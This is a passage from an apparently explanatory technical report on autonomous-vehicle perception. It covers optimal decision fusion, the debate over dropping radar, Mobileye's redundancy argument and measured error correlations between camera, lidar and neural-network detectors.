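The "any of two" rule cuts collisions by more than a third on a road where one encounter in ten involves a real obstacle. It increases them by two thirds on a road where only one in a hundred does, because the car brakes for nothing more often. Adding a third channel under the "any" rule increases collisions on both roads, because it removes misses that were already rare and adds another 1 percent of false alarms. "Two of three" is far better than the other rules on both roads, but the table assumes that all three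 channels are equally good and completely independent.

### The best weighted vote

A plain vote gives good and bad channels the same influence. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out how much influence each should have. Before any channel reports, the odds that the obstacle is real are s/(1 − s). By Bayes' theorem, a yes from a channel multiplies these odds by (1 − m)/f, since it gives a yes with probability 1 − m if the obstacle is real and f if it isn't. A no multiplies them by m/(1 − f). If the channels are independent, all the factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

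L = ln(s/(1 − s)) + the sum of ln((1 − m)/f) over channels with a yes + the sum of ln(m/(1 − f)) over channels with a no.

These logarithms are the channels' weights. The car should brake when the expected harm of driving on exceeds that of braking, which happens when L is greater than ln(b/a).

A channel with a 1 percent rate of each type of error has a weight of ln(99), or about +4.6, for a yes and −4.6 for a no. On the road where 10 percent of obstacles are real, L starts at −2.2 and the car should brake when L is above −3.0, so the channels' weights must add up to more than −0.8. If two such channels disagree, their weights add up to zero and the car brakes, so the best rule is "any of two", as the table also shows. On the road where 1 percent of obstacles are real, the weights must add up to more than 1.6, so one yes and one no are not enough and the best rule is "both of two".

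Viswanathan and Varshney point out that the weighted vote reduces to "at least k of n" when the channels are identical. The "any", "all" and majority rules are special cases, and each is right for certain error rates, consequences of error and roads.

The formula needs accurate values of m, f and s, which are hard to obtain. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* says that the error rates are not readily available in practice, and proposes a system that estimates them while running by treating its own combined decision as the truth. This could work well when the channels make different mistakes, but if several share a mistake, the combined decision will also be wrong, and the system will reduce the weight of the one channel that was right.

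The rule is also the best way to combine outputs only when they have already been reduced to yes or no. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues note in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) that a system with access to the underlying measurements can do better, because a yes or no discards the channel's degree of confidence.

### Can radar make a camera worse?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claims that extra sensors can make a car less safe. In May 2021, Tesla announced that it was removing radar from its new cars. Several engineers had warned against this, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*, which cites the Washington Post. Musk explained that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio (quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility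 Conditions*). In August 2025, he added a more general argument about what he called sensor contention, asking "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" in a post reproduced by Teslarati. Waymo takes the opposite view, and an executive there considers lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions", according to Mathews (2025) in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*.

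When sensors disagree, as in Musk's question, Chair and Varshney's rule adds up the weights of the sensors on each side and chooses the side with the larger total, after adjusting for how common real obstacles are and how harmful each kind of error is. A radar with high error rates gets a small weight, so it rarely changes the decision.

Adding correctly weighted evidence therefore cannot raise the minimum expected error. If the best rule for braking based on the camera's output alone causes 29 collisions per 100,000 encounters, the best rule for the camera and a radar together causes at most 29, because rules that don't use the radar are still available. This holds even if the sensors' errors are correlated, but the weights must then come from the probabilities of each combination of outputs. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* derives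 this more general rule, which becomes Chair and Varshney's when all the correlations are zero.

But the argument applies to the best possible rule, and a real car may use a much worse one. Suppose engineers add a poor detector, with 30 percent misses and 20 percent false alarms, to a camera with 1 percent of each. The weights are ln(0.7/0.2) = +1.25 when the poor detector reports an obstacle and ln(0.3/0.8) = −0.98 when it doesn't. Neither is large enough to outweigh the camera's 4.6. The table shows the results on the road where 10 percent of obstacles are real.

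| How the car combines the verdicts | Misses | False alarms | Collisions per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 1% | 29 |
| Correct weights | 1% | 1% | 29 |
| Any channel | 0.3% | 20.8% | 193 |
| Both channels | 30.7% | 0.2% | 616 |
| Weights that let the poor detector overrule the camera | 30% | 20% | 780 |

With correct weights, adding the poor detector makes no difference. Under the "any" rule, adding it removes 0.7 percentage points of misses but adds 19.8 points of false alarms, and collisions rise almost sevenfold. Adding it under this rule would reduce collisions only if a percentage point of misses caused more than 28 times as many collisions as a point of false alarms. On this road, it causes about 2.2 times as many.

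The last row could occur if engineers measured the detector's two error rates on an empty test track, found both to be 0.1 percent, and gave the detector a weight of 6.9. The detector would then override the camera whenever they disagreed, even on a road full of bridges and metal signs, where its real error rates were 30 and 20 percent.

A poor detector can still be useful when better channels disagree. If the car has a lidar as good as its camera, the best rule for combining the two is "any", which results in 18 collisions per 100,000 encounters. When the two disagree, their weights cancel out, so the poor detector's weight of 1.25 or −0.98 is enough to decide the outcome. Adding the poor detector as a tie-breaker reduces collisions to 16 per 100,000.

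The camera's weight should also change with the conditions. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) reports Musk's statement that pets, which are hard to see in the dark, limit the service at night. Suppose that in the dark the camera's miss rate rises to 20 percent while its false alarm rate stays at 1 percent. The weight of a no from the camera shrinks from −4.6 to −1.6, so a yes from the poor detector is now enough to make the car brake even when the camera's answer is no. There would be 409 collisions per 100,000 encounters with the camera alone and 307 with the correctly weighted pair, so the poor detector, which added nothing to the camera by day, would prevent a quarter of the collisions at night.

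Sterling Anderson, a former head of Tesla's Autopilot programme who is now chief product officer at General Motors, similarly argues that radar keeps working in some conditions that impair cameras, according to Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk*.

Speed estimates provide a simple example of Musk's remark about the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose a camera estimates another car's speed with a typical error of 1 metre per second, a noisy radar has a typical error of 3, and the two errors are independent. A plain average has an error of about 1.6, so adding the radar makes the estimate worse than the camera's alone. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error gives the radar a tenth of the weight and reduces the error to about 0.95.

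Adding even a good sensor can raise the error rate if the software wrongly treats it as independent evidence. Suppose a camera has a 1 percent rate of each type of error and a lidar has a 0.1 percent rate. The camera has a weight of 4.6 and the lidar 6.9, so the software follows the lidar whenever they disagree, and the pair errs 0.1 percent of the time. If a second camera feeds the same network and makes the same mistakes as the first, but the software counts both, the cameras have a combined weight of 9.2. They then outvote the lidar, and the error rate rises to 1 percent.

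Musk may therefore be right that radar made a particular version of Tesla's software worse. Older automotive radars confuse bridges with stopped vehicles, and a fusion program that gave them too much weight would have braked for bridges. Turning the radar off would have fixed this, but so would giving it less weight. Neither of Musk's posts gives error rates, so they don't show which explanation applies to Tesla. His general claim that disagreement between sensors necessarily increases risk is wrong, because a car with only a camera avoids disagreement by having no other sensor to reveal the camera's mistakes.

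Better arguments for leaving a sensor out are that it costs money and takes engineering time, and that developers cannot weight it correctly if they cannot estimate its error rates under each condition. In July 2026 Musk also treated Volvo's decision to drop lidar as confirmation of his view. But according to Motor24's *Elon Musk usa recuo da Volvo para revalidar aposta da Tesla*, Volvo's partnership with its lidar supplier, Luminar, ended because Luminar became insolvent, so the decision is weak evidence about whether lidar made the cars safer.

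### Mobileye's case for two of three

Redundancy could also greatly reduce the testing needed to demonstrate safety. If two channels fail independently, each with probability p, both fail with probability p². A tester can therefore show that the chance of both failing is very small by testing each channel only enough to establish the much larger p.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much less test driving is needed if a car's perception fails only when every channel fails. Their easiest target is one fatal perception failure in five billion kilometres, which takes about 15 billion failure-free kilometres to demonstrate directly. With two independent channels, the tester only has to show that each fails no more than once in about 71,000 kilometres. To have 95 percent confidence in both results together, the tester allows each a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, which raises the required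 test distance from 3.0 to 3.7 times the target distance per failure. Each channel then needs about 260,000 failure-free kilometres, and the total for both is roughly 28,700 times less than in the direct test.

Weast applies the same reasoning to a camera channel and a radar-and-lidar channel. He calculates that if each fails once in 10,000 hours, both fail together once in 100 million hours. But this calculation covers only misses. If each channel also gave a dangerous false alarm once in 10,000 hours, a car that braked whenever either channel reported an obstacle would have one every 5,000 hours.

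Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with both missed dangers and false alarms with three channels and a majority vote. Each channel classifies the current situation as dangerous or not, and the car responds if at least two classify it as dangerous. The channels should rely on different technologies, and separate teams should engineer them. The target is at most one safety-critical perception error, of either kind, in a billion hours of driving.

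The argument doesn't require perfect independence. For any two channels, it assumes only that

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs),

where c limits how far the channels may depart from independence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call errors that meet this condition "one side c-approximate independent". If the channels are independent, c is 1. If c is 10, they may fail together ten times as often as independent channels would. Put another way, c limits how many times more likely one channel's error becomes once another has made the same kind of error.

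The rest takes three steps:

1. If each channel misses a danger with probability p at most, any given pair misses it together with probability cp² at most.
2. The vote misses a danger only if at least one of the three pairs does, so its miss rate is at most 3cp².
3. The same limit applies to false alarms, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp².

With c = 1 and p = one in 100,000, the limit is 0.6 errors per billion hours, which meets the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 100,000 test examples per channel are enough, instead of about a billion for the whole system.

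These are order-of-magnitude figures. By the zero-failure formula, showing one of the error rates with 95 percent confidence takes 300,000 hours without an error. Showing all six rates, two for each of the three channels, with 95 percent joint confidence takes about 480,000 hours per channel. A hundred cars driving day and night could collect that in under seven months, whereas the direct test needs three billion hours.

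### How large may c be?

To keep 6cp² below one in a billion, c can be at most

c ≤ 1/(6 × 10⁹ × p²).

For channels that err once in 100,000 hours, this gives a c of 1.67. Of the hours in which one channel errs, another may make the same error in at most one in 60,000. Channels that always failed together would have a c of 100,000, so 1.67 is very close to complete independence.

The larger c is, the lower each channel's error rate has to be. The table gives the required rate for each channel and the failure-free hours needed to demonstrate that rate for one channel with 95 percent confidence.

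| c | Highest permitted error rate per channel | Failure-free test hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in 77,000 hours | 230,000 |
| 14 | one in 290,000 hours | 870,000 |
| 100 | one in 770,000 hours | 2.3 million |
| 1,000 | one in 2.4 million hours | 7.3 million |
| 10,000 | one in 7.7 million hours | 23 million |

The required testing grows only with the square root of c. Even with c = 100, each channel needs about 1,300 times fewer hours than the direct test. Testing the channels separately can therefore still take far fewer hours when there is a fair amount of dependence between them, as long as the tester knows how large c is and the channels are good enough.

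A shared weather condition can easily push c above 1.67. In the earlier fog example, 5 percent of encounters happened in fog, where a detector was 100 times more likely to miss an obstacle. Suppose two channels both have these miss rates and fail independently of each other within fog and within clear weather. Overall, they still fail together about 14 times as often as the product of their average miss rates, because most of each channel's misses occur in the same 5 percent of encounters.

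Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons for expecting a small c. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while metal objects can cause errors in radar but are unlikely to cause them in cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but they argue that the camera misses objects while the lidar detects objects that aren't there, because of reflections from particles in the air. The model counts misses and false alarms separately, so these errors don't coincide.

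The argument about radar and cameras is stronger than the one about lidar. Fog also shortens a lidar's range and removes points from real objects, so the lidar may well miss the same pedestrian as the camera. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a lidar affected by fog would make the car drive slowly, because its channel would classify high speeds as dangerous, and that an unnecessary emergency stop would then do little harm. But under a strict majority vote, the lidar could not slow the car unless another channel gave the same output, so it would need a separate means of limiting the speed. Their paper contains no measurements of c, and the experiments on joint failures, discussed next, are less encouraging than its examples.

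Measuring c directly would take six times as long as the direct test that the argument was meant to avoid. If the target is divided equally among all three pairs and both kinds of error, each pair may make a given error together at most once in six billion hours. Demonstrating that takes 18 billion hours without a joint error. Testers can find joint failures faster by seeking out fog, low sun and unusual obstacles, but they then need to know how common those conditions are in ordinary driving.

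The result also depends on whether c stays constant as the channels improve. Suppose instead that the error correlation between each pair stays at 0.1. When errors are rare, in about a tenth of the hours when one channel in a pair fails, the other fails too, however good the channels are. Halving each channel's error rate then only halves the joint failures, whereas it would quarter them if errors were independent. To meet the target, each channel could err only once in 600 million hours. Demonstrating that rate for one channel would take 1.8 billion hours, more than half as long as testing the whole car directly.

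## How often do cameras, radar and lidar fail together?

A second channel prevents a miss only when it detects an obstacle that the first channel missed. Benchmarks routinely report each detector's accuracy, but usually not how often two detectors miss the same obstacle. Even a low rate of shared misses can eliminate most of the benefit expected if the detectors failed independently.

### Correlation and joint misses

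Give each channel a score of 1 for an encounter it misses and 0 for one it doesn't. If both channels have a miss rate of p, each score has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Let J be the probability that both channels miss the same encounter. The covariance of the two scores is then J − p², and the error correlation r is the covariance divided by the variance:

r = (J − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Solving for J gives

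J = r × p(1 − p) + p².

The first term is the increase due to correlation, and the second is the joint miss rate of independent channels. If each channel misses one encounter in 10,000, p² is one in 100 million. A correlation of 0.01 adds almost exactly one in a million, so joint misses are about 100 times as frequent as they would be if the channels were independent. For channels with different miss rates p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes J = r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) + p₁p₂.

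When errors are rare, r is roughly the probability that the second channel errs in an encounter where the first has erred, according to *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017). Two cameras that each miss one encounter in 10,000 would share only one in 10,000 of their misses if their errors were independent. If they shared one in a hundred, they would fail together 100 times as often.

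The table shows how often two equally good channels miss the same encounter.

| Miss rate of each channel | Independent | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 990,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |

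With a correlation of r = 0.01, the second channel cuts misses by a factor of about 50 for the poor channels in the top row and about 100 for the better ones. This factor cannot exceed 1/r, which is 100 here.

A correlation also has to be measured very precisely to be useful. If two channels each miss one encounter in 10,000, a correlation of 0.004 makes joint misses 41 times as frequent as they would be if the misses were independent, but a table with two decimals would show it as 0.00. The correlation is also close to zero when two channels never miss the same encounter. If each misses 1 percent of encounters, it is only −0.01.

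### Some encounters are harder than others

As in the earlier fog example, errors can be correlated even if neither channel influences the other. Suppose two channels each miss 18.1 percent of encounters in the worst 5 percent of conditions and 0.1 percent in the rest, or 1 percent overall. Suppose also that their misses are independent within each condition.

If the same conditions are bad for both channels, the joint miss rate is

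0.05 × 0.181² + 0.95 × 0.001² = 0.00164,

or about 0.16 percent. If their bad conditions never overlap, one channel is always working well when the other is struggling, and the rate is

0.10 × 0.181 × 0.001 + 0.90 × 0.001² = 0.000019,

or about 0.0019 percent. Multiplying the two average miss rates gives 0.01 percent. That figure is 16 times too low in the first case and five times too high in the second, although a separate test of each channel would give the same 1 percent in both.

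If the sensors' bad conditions coincide, more than 99.9 percent of joint misses happen in them. Eliminating misses in good conditions would therefore barely change the joint miss rate, while halving each sensor's miss rate in bad conditions would cut it to about a quarter. Keeping the vehicle off the road in bad conditions would reduce the joint miss rate to one in a million, but only if the vehicle or its operator could reliably recognise those conditions.

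Two models from software engineering generalise the example. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, studied programs that separate teams write for the same task. They describe each input by its difficulty h, the probability that a program chosen at random from all those that such teams might write fails on it. Two programs chosen independently both fail on an input with probability h². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

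J = p² + variance of h.

A variance cannot be negative, so J is at least p², and it equals p² only if every input is equally difficult. Keeping the teams apart does not change this, because they still face the same hard inputs. In the example with coinciding conditions, the variance of h is 0.00154, which accounts for nearly all of the joint misses.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, allow the teams to use different methods, A and B, and give each method its own difficulty for every input. The formula becomes

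J = p_A × p_B + covariance of h_A and h_B.

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. A pair of channels can then fail together less often than independence predicts, as in the example where the bad conditions never overlap.

The second model describes a camera and a radar better. Darkness makes a pedestrian harder for the camera to detect but does not affect the radar. A pedestrian crossing in front of parked cars is hard for the radar to pick out but easy for the camera in daylight. At night, the same pedestrian is hard for both sensors to detect. The covariance therefore depends on how often the vehicle meets such combinations of conditions, and it can differ between cities.

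### Experiments with separately built programs and networks

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and up to eight failed on the same one. This was far more than independence predicts, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99 percent confidence level.

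Some students had made different mistakes that made their programs fail on the same awkward geometrical cases, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's model. A vote among several of the programs could still be more reliable than a typical single program, but an engineer could not calculate its reliability by multiplying the programs' failure rates.

Gottschalk and colleagues asked the same question about neural networks. They trained pairs of small image classifiers on two public collections, using handwritten letters from EMNIST and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR10. They varied whether the two networks in a pair shared their training images, their architecture and the method for setting their initial weights. The table shows the error correlations for four of the eight combinations.

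| Pair of networks | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the same | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Same images, different architecture and initial weights | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Different images, same architecture and initial weights | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Everything different | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Changing the networks' architecture or initial weights had almost no effect on the correlation between their errors. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation but also made them less accurate. In the most diverse pair of networks for classifying letters, each misclassified about 10.4 percent of the images. By the correlation formula, both were wrong on about 6.5 percent, compared with 1.1 percent if their errors had been independent. When one network was wrong, the other was also wrong 62 percent of the time.

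The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by the networks' combined uncertainty. The correlation was between 0.99 and 1 in the most certain group and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least certain. Some of the shared errors may come from mislabelled test images, on which two correct networks both count as wrong. If the errors are real, they are a problem for a car that relies on confidence scores to detect mistakes, because a second network was least likely to catch the confident ones.

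Networks can also learn to make different mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues added a training penalty that discouraged each network from repeating the other's wrong answers. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation for letters to about 0.5 and raised the combined pair's accuracy from 93.5 to almost 94.5 percent. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but mostly by making the networks worse. Their average accuracy fell from 91 to 72 percent.

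Larger groups of networks had the same problem. If five networks with 91 percent accuracy each made independent errors, all five would be wrong together on about one letter in 170,000. The five that Gottschalk and colleagues trained were all wrong together on about 4 percent of letters.

Showing each of five networks the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle helped more. The average correlation fell to about 0.25, although the individual networks were less accurate than those for letters. All five were wrong on about 3 percent of digits. Multiplying their separate error rates gives about 0.09 percent, so their errors were still far from independent.

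These experiments used tiny images and simple networks with error rates of 8 to 34 percent. The five views were all projections of the same kind of data, so they resemble several cameras around an object more than a camera, a lidar and a radar. Gottschalk and colleagues say the findings do not carry over directly to such different sensors. The experiments are good evidence that a second network on the same camera should not be treated as independent of the first, but weak evidence about how often a camera and a radar fail together.

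### Common causes

Physical differences between sensors remove some shared causes of failure but leave others. Possenti and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat failures as approximately independent when they come from isolated environmental problems, such as sunlight that blinds the camera while the radar still measures distance. They expect this approximation to fail when software faults freeze or delay the data before fusion, or when an outside disturbance combines with wear inside a sensor. The table adds examples of shared causes from vehicle design and neural network training.

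| Common cause | How it affects several channels |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | A parked van hides a child from the camera and lidar, and often from the radar |
| Fog, spray or falling snow | Particles in the air scatter light for both camera and lidar |
| Distant or small obstacle | The obstacle covers few pixels, returns few laser points and gives a weak radar echo |
| Dirt, ice or impact at the front | One splash or bump affects sensors mounted close together |
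| Shared power, clock or computer | One fault stops, delays or misaligns the data from every sensor |
| Shared training recordings | No network has seen an unusual vehicle or an animal on the road |
| Shared labels or definitions | Every network learns the same omission |

Sensors that rely on different physics can still fail together if their networks learn from the same faulty labels. Suppose that labellers regularly forget to draw boxes around people in wheelchairs. A camera network and a lidar network trained on these labels will both tend to miss such people, even if both sensors measure them clearly. If the test recordings have the same omission, the misses will not appear in the test results. Separate training data therefore has to include separate labels and separate instructions for labellers. A deliberate attack on several sensors can also make them fail together.

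*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a tool that simulates faults in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and searches for the safety violations they cause. Some of the simulated faults affect the camera and lidar together. Rain caused about 26 violations per test run on average, and rain combined with drops on both sensors caused about 39. Fog and mist caused fewer than one each. Electromagnetic interference with the lidar alone caused about 87, more than any fault that affected both sensors.

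These counts depend on how severe the simulated faults are and how the tool searches for violations, so they are not estimates of how often sensors fail on the road. They do show that a fault in one sensor can be at least as bad as faults in several sensors with a shared cause, if the system relies heavily on that one sensor.

Common causes also act on different timescales. Berk and colleagues distinguish effects that last a few seconds, such as a gust of rain, a low sun or an object that reflects poorly, from weather that changes over minutes or hours. For a single sensor, they average the error rate over the expected mix of weather. In a region with 65 percent sunshine, 15 percent rain, 5 percent snow and 15 percent cloud, testers would divide their driving time in the same proportions. This works for one sensor, but multiplying the averages for two sensors would ignore the fact that the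 same weather can impair both. Testers need to calculate the joint miss rate separately for each type of weather and then average the results.

### Real camera and lidar detectors

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compares StreamPETR, a camera-only detector, with TransFusion-L, a lidar-only detector, on the same nuScenes driving recordings. An object counted as detected if a predicted box with a confidence of at least 0.3 overlapped it sufficiently when seen from above. Of 187,544 labelled objects, both detectors missed 31.2 percent and both found 37.8 percent. Only the camera detector found 8.6 percent, and only the lidar detector found 22.4 percent.

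These figures imply that the camera detector missed 53.6 percent of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8 percent. If their misses had been independent, both detectors would have missed the same object 21.3 percent of the time. They actually did so 31.2 percent of the time, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.40. The table gives the same calculation for each distance range in the study.

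| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Distance is a shared source of difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Both detectors miss distant objects more often than nearby ones, so combining all distances makes their misses more correlated. But their misses are still correlated within every distance range, so other properties of the objects must matter too.

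The number of lidar points on an object is one factor linked to joint misses. Both detectors missed 82 percent of distant pedestrians with few lidar points, 2.6 times the average for all objects. Cao and colleagues also trained a program to predict the outcome for each object from its distance, direction, size, class, visibility and number of lidar points. The program predicted joint misses more accurately than any other outcome, so a large share of these misses follow a pattern that testers can look for.

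The detectors complement each other better for some objects than for others. The camera detector was the only one to find 16.8 percent of traffic cones and 2.9 percent of trucks. The figures correspond to an error correlation of 0.31 for pedestrians and 0.49 for cars. Adding a lidar to a camera may therefore help more with pedestrians than the correlation for all objects suggests, even though both detectors missed 37.1 percent of pedestrians.

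These miss rates are far too high for a vehicle, but they are per frame rather than per encounter, and they include objects that are far away, partly hidden or nowhere near the vehicle's path. Stronger detectors missed fewer objects together, so the percentages apply only to this pair of detectors. Cao and colleagues did not measure false alarms or compare weather conditions, and they leave radar for future work.

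The results also cannot be extrapolated directly to better channels. Within 10 metres, joint misses were 1.8 times as frequent as independence predicts. If that ratio also held for channels that each miss one encounter in 10,000, both would miss the same encounter once in 56 million. If the correlation r of 0.16 held instead, both would miss once in about 62,000, which is roughly 900 times as often. The ratio is the factor c from Mobileye's argument. It can never exceed one divided by the higher of the two miss rates, so it has to be small when miss rates are this high, even though 1.8 looks close to the very small value that the argument needs. Only measurements on much better detectors could show whether c or r stays roughly constant as detectors improve.

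### How much testing does dependence cost?

Berk and colleagues calculated how correlated errors affect a majority vote among three identical sensors. Each sensor takes a measurement every twentieth of a second and makes one dangerous error in ten million hours. A correlation of only 0.00001 makes the vote fail about seven million times as often as it would if the errors were independent. Even then, a single sensor would fail over 30,000 times as often as the vote.

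They also calculated how much error-free testing each sensor would need for the sensors' combined vote to meet a target of one error in ten million hours. If the sensors were independent, 40 hours each would be enough. With a correlation of 0.0001, each would need up to 5,900 hours, and if they were completely dependent, 19.2 million hours.

The figure of 40 hours is very low partly because the model counts two errors as joint only if they happen in the same twentieth of a second. A later German paper, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), uses a half-second window and a target of one error in a billion hours. Each of three independent sensors may then err about once in 670 hours. With a one-hour window, as in Mobileye's argument, each could err only once in about 55,000 hours. A short window suits only short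 errors. A low sun can blind a camera for ten seconds, and a lidar error at any point in that time would leave the car without either sensor. Counting errors per encounter avoids much of this problem.

Berk and colleagues argue that sensors with different physical principles should be only weakly dependent. This is plausible, but they present no measurements to support it, and they call the dependence between sensor technologies an open research question. They also point out that some conditions disable a sensor for a while, such as darkness for a camera or dirt for a lidar. An engineer could account for this by assuming, for example, that three sensors work 80 percent of the time and two work the other 20 percent.

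Accounting for times when one sensor isn't working can matter more than a small correlation between sensor failures. Suppose that each working sensor independently misses the obstacle in one encounter in 1,000, and the car brakes only if two sensors report it. With three working sensors, the car fails to brake in about three encounters per million. With two, it fails in about 2,000 per million, because both must detect the obstacle. If three sensors work in 80 percent of encounters and two in the other 20 percent, the average is about 400 failures per million, more than 130 times the rate with all three working.

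Correlation similarly reduces the savings in testing that Gottschalk and colleagues calculated. Two independent channels cut the amount of test data by a factor of about 28,700, but with a correlation of 0.01 the factor is at most 100. It drops to about 41 if the channels are tested on separate data and both results together must hold with 95 percent confidence. In their easiest case, the number of labelled frames would then fall from 1.5 trillion to 37 billion. With the lowest correlations they measured for their networks, the reduction would be at most about tenfold.

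A developer would therefore have to prove that the correlation is extremely low, and this proof takes about as much data as testing the whole system. Let T be the highest acceptable joint miss rate. Two independent channels would each need a miss rate of √T. To keep joint misses at about that level, the correlation must also be no larger than about √T, since the extra term in the formula is roughly r × p. The statistical error of a measured correlation is about 1/√N after N observations. For 95 percent confidence that r is below √T, even if the measured correlation is exactly zero, a tester needs

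N ≈ 2.7/T.

The direct test needs 3/T kilometres of driving, where T is the target failure rate per kilometre. For a target of one fatal perception failure in five billion kilometres, the direct test takes 15 billion kilometres and proving low correlation takes about 13.5 billion. The two figures are close because ruling out joint misses above some rate requires driving far enough that at least one would probably have occurred at that rate.

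Testers can avoid some of this work by measuring each channel separately in each condition and multiplying the channels' miss rates for that condition. In the earlier example, each channel misses 18.1 percent of encounters in the same bad conditions, and testers could calculate the joint miss rate of 0.16 percent from that. This method requires far fewer joint misses in the test data, but it captures only the dependence caused by conditions that the testers have identified. A shared labelling error or an unusual obstacle could still make the channels fail together.

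### Estimating reliability without labels

Labelling driving data is expensive, so Berk, Straub and their colleagues proposed a way to estimate sensor error rates from unlabelled data. Their method, in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, compares the outputs of redundant sensors with each other instead of with a reference. A manufacturer could then use recordings from its whole fleet, which cover many more situations than a test programme.

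The method treats the true state of the road as unknown. A statistical model has parameters for how often an obstacle is present, how often each sensor detects it and how often each gives a false alarm. The software then looks for the parameter values that best explain how often each combination of sensor outputs occurs. For instance, if two sensors usually report an obstacle and a third usually doesn't, the third probably has a high miss rate.

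Three sensors can produce eight combinations of yes and no. Their frequencies add up to 100 percent, so the data provide seven independent numbers. If the sensors' errors are independent, the model also has seven unknowns: the share of encounters with an obstacle, three miss rates and three false alarm rates. The data are then just sufficient to estimate them all. If the sensors can also fail together, there are more unknowns than numbers, and the engineer has to make an assumption about how the errors depend on each other. Berk and colleagues state that the method finds the correct error rates as long as the dependence model is adequate.

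The results of Cao and colleagues show what can happen if it isn't. Suppose that an engineer has the outputs of their two detectors but no labels, and ignores false alarms to keep the calculation simple. For every 100 real objects, the recordings contain 37.8 that both detectors found, 8.6 that only the camera detector found and 22.4 that only the lidar detector found. Assuming independence, the estimated number that both missed is

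8.6 × 22.4 / 37.8 = 5.1.

The true number is 31.2. The engineer would also estimate a miss rate of 37 percent for the camera detector, when the true rate is 54 percent, and 19 percent for the lidar detector, when the true rate is 40 percent. Objects that both detectors miss do not appear in either output, so more recordings of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

Two studies tested the method against labelled data. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) found that the method's estimates were of the same order of magnitude as the labelled values but did not match them exactly. Such estimates are useful for finding a bad sensor, but less useful for a safety calculation. If the estimated miss rates of two sensors are each a third of the true rate, their product is a ninth of the true product, even before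 accounting for any correlation between the misses.

In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to Waymo's public driving data. They converted each sensor's list of objects into a yes or no for whether an object was present in the surrounding area, then estimated the sensors' reliability from these answers. Some estimates were close to the true values, but the results were not robust to changes in the method's parameters. Kryda and colleagues could use labels to see which settings worked, but an engineer with only unlabelled fleet data would need another way to choose them.

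## What does the binary model leave out?

Kryda and colleagues reduced a sensor's list of objects to a yes or no, which discards each object's position, speed and class. A planner needs all three. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of perception error: misses, false alarms, wrong classes and wrong measurements. The binary model covers only the first two.

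### Detected, but in the wrong place

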